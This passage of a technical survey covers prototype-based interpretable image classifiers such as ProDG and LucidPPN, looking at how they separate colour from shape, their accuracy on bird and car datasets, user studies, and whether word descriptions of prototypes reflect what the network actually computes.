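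Their questionnaire had six tasks. Participants rated how similar the generated pictures were to the input image, whether the highlighted features were visible in it, and how well the pictures went together. They also chose between sets of prototypes for different classes, between explanation methods, and between versions of ProDG. Only the choice between classes had a correct answer, and participants got it right 73 per cent of the time on ImageNet, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Borycki and colleagues report lower accuracy on CUB. Distinguishing a correct class from a random one is much easier on ImageNet, where the classes include both animals and vehicles.

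The p-value for the 73 per cent, 0.00003, corresponds to about 65 to 80 answers, which would be only 20 to 30 people at three ImageNet questions each. Borycki and colleagues compare their result with 57 per cent for EPIC and 59 per cent for InfoDisent, two methods that use patches of real photographs. But EPIC's p-value would require at least 500 answers, so its figure probably comes from a different study. The ProtoConcepts figure in the same comparison is the one Ma and colleagues had published.

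Participants did compare three of the methods directly when they chose which one best explained an image. On a scale where 1 is the best rank, ProDG averaged 1.85, InfoDisent 1.95 and EPIC 2.20. Borycki and colleagues report a significant difference between ProDG and InfoDisent but none between ProDG and EPIC. That cannot be right given these ranks, because the second gap is more than three times the first. At most, participants slightly preferred the generated pictures.

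### Whether the network uses what the patches share

All of these methods leave the user to guess which feature the patches share. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of a prototype still depends on the user's own visual system. Even if everyone guesses the same feature, the network may be using a different shared feature.

Suppose a prototype responds partly to compression, as with Hoffmann and colleagues' compressed photographs, and its ten best matches are all heads of one species from compressed photographs. The set would look consistent, and its purity could be 1. Users would conclude that the prototype stands for that bird's head, and seeing ten more patches would only make them more confident.

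Patches from other species can show a user that she has guessed a prototype's meaning wrong, as they did for the prototype that seemed to show webbed feet, but they are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues found that sharing prototypes between species, as ProtoPool does, seemed to make the concepts less clear. A method that aims for consistent-looking patches may therefore remove the examples that would correct her.

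Generated pictures could in principle solve this, since a generator can produce a spotted bird in any colour. ProDG does not take full advantage of this ability, because it starts each prompt from the name of a class and uses a penalty to keep the prompt close to that name. If the prompt starts from "tortoise", the pictures for a channel may all show tortoises, even if the channel responds only to the pattern on the shell.

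Splitting a prototype has a similar weakness. A user may separate heads from wings, but YoursProtoP learns the division from about ten patches, and the two groups may also differ in something else, such as the background. The new prototypes could then sort those patches correctly but missort others.

Removing a concept is a more direct test of what the network uses. Pardyl and colleagues delete one concept at a time from DisParQ's description of an image and measure how far the predicted class's score falls. In their examples, the four most important concepts account for 56 to 100 per cent of the total fall. This shows that the prediction depends on those concepts, but deleting a wheel removes its shape, colour and texture together, so the test doesn't show which of these matters.

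DisParQ also provides evidence that a user who correctly identifies every part would still be missing information that a classifier uses. When Pardyl and colleagues removed the codes that record how each concept appears, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on DisParQ's output fell by 12.2 points. They also warn that visually coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations.

Ma and colleagues describe their method as complementary to attribute scores, and the two could be combined to test a user's guess about a prototype. If all the patches in a set appear to share a shade of blue, a user might guess that the network relies on that color. High local hue scores throughout the set would support the guess, while scores close to zero would indicate that the network does not need the color.

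## Separating colour inside the model, and describing prototypes in words

A designer can give colour its own part of the network instead of measuring how much colour matters after training. Pach and colleagues did this in LucidPPN, which gives every match one score for colour and another for shape and texture, then multiplies them.

### How LucidPPN classifies a photograph

LucidPPN works with two copies of each photograph. In the grey copy, one brightness value replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel (r, g and b):

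w = 0.299r + 0.587g + 0.114b

In the grey copy of the image, a pure red (255, 0, 0) and a medium green (0, 130, 0) both become 76, so the branch of the network that processes this copy receives the same value for both. This grey branch has a ConvNeXt backbone and outputs a 28 by 28 grid. In each cell, every prototype receives a grey score between 0 and 1 for shape and texture.

The other copy keeps its colours but shrinks to 28 by 28 pixels, one for each cell. Six small layers turn each pixel into a colour score for every prototype, also between 0 and 1. They process each pixel separately, so a cell's colour score cannot depend on shapes or on colours elsewhere in the photograph.

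Every species has one prototype for each part of the bird, always in the same order. The most accurate version uses 12 parts, which makes 2,400 prototypes on CUB. LucidPPN multiplies the two scores in every cell, keeps the highest product for each prototype, and averages these products over the species' parts to get the species' score. In an example with four parts, a Lazuli Bunting's products are 0.90, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.72, so its score is 0.86.

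The model multiplies the scores from its two branches, so a low score in either is enough to reject a match. Suppose a bird's head has a grey score of 0.9 for two species, but a colour score of 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other. The products are 0.81 and 0.18. A user can see that the head has the right shape and texture for both species, but that its colour rules out the second.

### The three loss terms

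The training objective adds up three penalties:

L = 1.4 L_D + L_S + L_A

All three use binary cross-entropy, which grows as a score p moves away from its target. The loss is −log(p) when the target is 1 and −log(1 − p) when the target is 0.

- L_D compares the grey scores for the photograph's true species with outlines of the body parts. The outlines come from PDiscoNet, a separate network that learns to divide objects into parts using only class labels. This term keeps the same prototype on the same part in every species.
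- L_S rewards the grey branch for identifying the species without colour.
- L_A rewards the products of the two scores for identifying the species.

The model separates colour from shape and texture by using two copies of the photograph. Pach and colleagues attribute this separation to L_S, but L_S only pushes the grey branch to classify as well as it can alone. Without L_D, accuracy drops and a species' prototypes all end up on the same body part.

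The separation is also incomplete, because the colour copy still contains brightness. The colour branch can calculate w from a pixel's red, green and blue values, so a high colour score for a black wing may mean only that the wing is dark. Pach and colleagues tried a version that separates the two kinds of information better by giving the colour branch only the hue. Its accuracy was within half a point of the original's on three of their four datasets and 0.9 points lower on flowers.

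### What the display shows

The cell with the highest product does not necessarily have the highest grey score or the highest colour score. The table shows an invented prototype with two possible matches.

| Location | Grey score | Colour score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Back | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

LucidPPN uses 0.48, the product of the two scores from the bird's back, so only those two scores explain the result. A display that combined the highest score from each branch would show 0.9 and 0.8, whose product is 0.72, although no part of the bird matches that well. A display that took both scores from the cell with the highest grey score would show a product of 0.18.

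Pach and colleagues' display points to the location with the highest product. They also say they read the colour where the prototype is "most active". This rules out combining scores from two locations, but "most active" could mean either the highest product or the highest grey score. We cannot tell which from their examples, because the products appear to be calculated from scores rounded to one decimal place. The bunting's 0.81, for instance, could stand for any true product between about 0.72 and 0.90.

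Each prototype appears as five grey patches, a colour bar and five coloured patches. The grey patches have the highest grey scores and the coloured patches have the highest products, so the two sets can come from different photographs. LucidPPN has no projection step, and a displayed patch does not have to match its prototype perfectly. On CUB, 61 per cent of the displayed patches had a product above 0.9. An extra loss term raised this to 95 per cent but slightly reduced accuracy.

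The colour bar is a sample of the colours in the ten patches with the highest products, with similar colours placed together. It addresses the objection that a hue score does not identify a particular colour, but it shows which colours occur in the patches, not which ones the colour branch requires. If all ten patches include some green leaves, green will appear in the bar even if it lowers the colour score.

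A more faithful bar would be easy to make, because a colour score depends on only three numbers. A program could try colours from the whole range and display the ones that score highly. In their 2024 preprint, Pach and colleagues did something similar with 125 evenly spaced colours, but only to count how many each prototype rejected.

### Accuracy, and how much the model relies on colour

The table compares LucidPPN with earlier models and with two controls. One is the grey branch alone, and the other is a single branch that receives ordinary colour photographs but has the same architecture and part outlines.

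| Model | CUB (%) | Stanford Cars (%) | Stanford Dogs (%) | Oxford Flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 86.1 | 77.4 | 92.1 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 88.9 | 71.7 | 92.7 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| Grey branch alone | 80.1 | 91.7 | 79.0 | 93.6 |
| LucidPPN | 81.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 | 95.0 |
| Single branch with colour | 86.6 | 91.9 | 82.7 | 95.6 |

LucidPPN was more accurate than the earlier models on cars and flowers, but less accurate than the single branch on all four datasets. LucidPPN and the single branch use the same part outlines and backbone, so the difference in accuracy comes from separating colour. It was 5.1 points on birds, 3.3 on dogs, 0.6 on flowers and 0.3 on cars.

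The controls also show how much useful colour information LucidPPN loses. On CUB, using colour photographs instead of grey ones raised the accuracy of a single branch by 6.5 points, but adding the colour branch to the grey one raised it by only 1.4. One likely reason is that the colour branch processes each pixel alone. It can detect red and black, but not a red stripe next to a black one, and the grey branch cannot detect that the stripe is red.

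On Stanford Cars, colour made almost no difference with either design. Pach and colleagues attribute this to cars of the same model coming in different colours. The single-branch control supports this explanation, since it was free to use any colour pattern in the photographs but gained only 0.2 points.

However, a network can rely on colour even where it does not need to. Pach and colleagues took test photographs of the Lamborghini Aventador, which is typically red in this dataset, and turned the cars green or yellow. In 24 cases, the single branch mistook the car for a Lamborghini model that is usually green or yellow, while LucidPPN was right. The reverse happened three times. Pach and colleagues chose this class as an illustration, so the counts do not show how common such errors are. But the errors show that we cannot conclude colour has little influence on the predictions just because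 it adds little accuracy.

A test on CUB supports the same point. Pach and colleagues shifted the hue of each photograph by a random amount, then corrected each pixel's brightness.

| Model | Original photographs (%) | Shifted hue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9 | 53.0 |
| Grey branch alone | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| LucidPPN | 81.9 | 71.7 |

The grey branch's result was known in advance because the brightness correction leaves the grey copy unchanged. LucidPPN lost 10.2 points, a third of what PIP-Net lost, and did worse than its own grey branch. Correct colours add only 1.6 points in this comparison, but wrong colours remove much more because a low colour score can cancel a high grey score.

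The same correction would improve the attribute-score method, whose hue shift can also change how bright a bird looks.

### What users understood

Pach and colleagues tested the explanations on 90 people recruited through Clickworker, a platform for small paid tasks. Each person answered ten questions about birds that all the models had classified correctly. They saw prototypes, without scores, for the two species a model had ranked highest, and guessed which species it had chosen.

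| Explanation | Participants | Correct guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 30 | 60.0 |
| LucidPPN | 30 | 67.9 |
| Single branch with colour | 30 | 69.9 |

Participants did better with LucidPPN than with PIP-Net (p = 0.044), but the single-branch control, which doesn't separate colour, did just as well. Pach and colleagues therefore attribute most of the improvement to the part outlines. Their 2024 preprint has the same results for LucidPPN and PIP-Net but lacks this control, so its readers could easily have credited the improvement to separating colour.

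LucidPPN's advantage over PIP-Net is uncertain. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly −1 to 17 points. Participants also saw four parts for every LucidPPN species but only about three on average for PIP-Net, so they had less information with PIP-Net.

A second study tested whether people could tell when colour mattered. Forty participants rated the influence of colour on LucidPPN's predictions from 1 to 5, and half of them saw the numerical scores. Colour counted as important if LucidPPN was right about a photograph but its grey branch alone was wrong, and as unimportant if both were right.

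Participants were correct 49.5 per cent of the time without the scores, which is no better than guessing, and 60.9 per cent of the time with them (p = 0.016). The grey patches and the colour bar therefore did not show people how much colour mattered. This is unsurprising, since the pictures describe a prototype but not how well the new photograph matches its colour.

The study's design may partly explain the modest result with scores. Each question showed only one randomly chosen part, while the correct answer depended on the whole bird. If the colour of the belly had decided the classification, a participant shown only the head could have read its scores correctly and still answered wrongly.

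### Descriptions in words

A description in words can name both a part and its colour. Elhadri and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, could describe a prototype as "a bird's head with orange and blue coloring". Pach and colleagues also think that text could make LucidPPN's prototypes easier to interpret, although they note that fields such as histopathology often have no standard words for what an image shows.

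Elhadri and colleagues object that the text describes only what the vision-language model detects in the patch. Suppose two classifiers each have a prototype from the same patch of an orange beak, but one prototype depends on the beak's colour and the other on its shape. A vision-language model that receives only the patch cannot tell the two prototypes apart. It would probably mention the white neck for the white pelican prototype, even though lowering the contrast hardly changed the match.

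They contrast such text with controlled changes to the input, such as altering a colour and checking whether the prototype still responds. Because the altered photograph goes through the classifier itself, the result depends on what the classifier computes. (The survey's authors include one of the designers of the attribute scores and one of LucidPPN's, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it.)

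Controlled changes have limits too, since an alteration may affect more than one attribute, and they can test only properties someone has thought of. A description might mention a feature that nobody had considered, such as a pale ring around the eye.

Recent systems for describing the features of larger networks have the same weakness to different degrees. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) studies CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. It builds its descriptions by asking a language model which visual features distinguish a named category. These descriptions come from general knowledge about the category, so they would be the same for any classifier.

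*Through the LENS* (2026) instead gives a vision-language model the images and text that activate a component most strongly, and asks for the pattern they share, even if the examples look like noise. The same instruction would produce a description even for a prototype whose patches have nothing in common, and a user could mistake that prototype for a clear concept. *Prototype Language Models* (2026), which uses the language model Claude to name the prototypes of a text network, presents the names only as summaries of "surface behavior". It also recommends inspecting other evidence, including the effects of removing or amplifying a prototype.

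An odd description may still be faithful to the model. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) lists phrases for the species in CUB. Those for the Green Violetear, a hummingbird, include "iridescent blue-green back" and "chili peppers". "Chili peppers" looks like a mistake, but CLIP may really associate it with the species. CLIP also may not use the colour of the back, even though that description looks right.

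Some checks test only whether a description fits the picture. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024), a GPT model receives a description and an image with the active region highlighted, and answers 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not. "Orange beak" would pass for any prototype that highlights an orange beak, even one that depends only on the beak's shape.

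Other methods try to connect the words to the network's computation. *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026) describes an earlier method that explained a cat prediction with the word "cushions" because it described the whole image. The paper's own method, TEXTER, aims to translate only the features that matter to the decision. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) goes further by artificially activating a visual feature and prompting the model to describe what is in the image. As a control for what the model would have answered anyway, it records the answers for a blank image without this intervention. A ProtoPNet has no language model attached to its backbone, so a developer would have to connect one before using this technique, and the connection could introduce its own errors.

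Words can also be part of the classifier. *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis* (2024) combines part prototypes with semantic concepts and uses both for recognition. This avoids guessing the words after training, but someone still has to check that a prototype labelled "orange" responds to orange.

The same check would work for descriptions written after training. If "a bird's head with orange colouring" accurately describes a prototype, the similarity score should fall more when a program recolours the orange feathers than when it recolours something else. A developer could test each property in a description this way and delete those that don't affect the score.

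An experimenter could also check whether a prototype's description helps someone predict the classifier's scores. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a procedure that would suit this test. One model describes the shape in each of several pictures, and another tries to find the matching pair from the descriptions alone. This was about as accurate as answering from the pictures, so the descriptions contained most of what the model had extracted about the shapes. For prototypes, the second model would read descriptions of a prototype and two patches, then choose the patch that the classifier scores higher. Accurate choices would show that words can convey which patch the classifier prefers, though not necessarily why.

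### Building the separation in, or measuring it afterwards

Attribute scores leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged, but LucidPPN's separation of colour lowers it by up to 5.1 points. However, LucidPPN calculates its colour scores as part of each prediction, while attribute scores require extra passes through the network.

Attribute scores also cover more properties than LucidPPN, which combines shape and texture in its grey score. Pach and colleagues hope to separate the two in future work, and Elhadri and colleagues recommend learning separate prototypes for each property. Separating shape from texture is harder than separating colour, because no simple conversion removes texture from a photograph and leaves shape intact.

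A network can learn to rely less on texture without reporting how much it still relies on it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) combines prototypes with a penalty on texture and tests the network on images that have one object's shape and another's texture. The network classified 29.7 per cent of these images by texture and 29.8 per cent by shape, compared with 55.1 and 19.1 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Texture therefore still decided about as many answers as shape did, and a user would not know which had decided a particular match.

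The network in *DisParQ* separates a part's identity from its appearance, but it does not divide that appearance into colour, shape and texture.

LucidPPN shows the effect of colour more faithfully than a hue score does. A user can multiply LucidPPN's colour and grey scores to check how far a low colour score reduced a match, whereas a hue score also depends on how strongly a program altered the photograph. However, LucidPPN's colour score can still reflect brightness, and its grey score comes from a deep backbone as opaque as ProtoPNet's.

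LucidPPN's scores also explain only LucidPPN. A hospital that wants to know why its existing classifier matched two scans needs a method that tests that classifier, because training another network that uses colour differently would not explain the match.

A developer who is free to choose the model can combine the two approaches. A program could warp or denoise the grey copy and record how far LucidPPN's grey score falls. This would measure shape and texture separately while leaving the colour score unchanged, though denoising could still alter some shapes.
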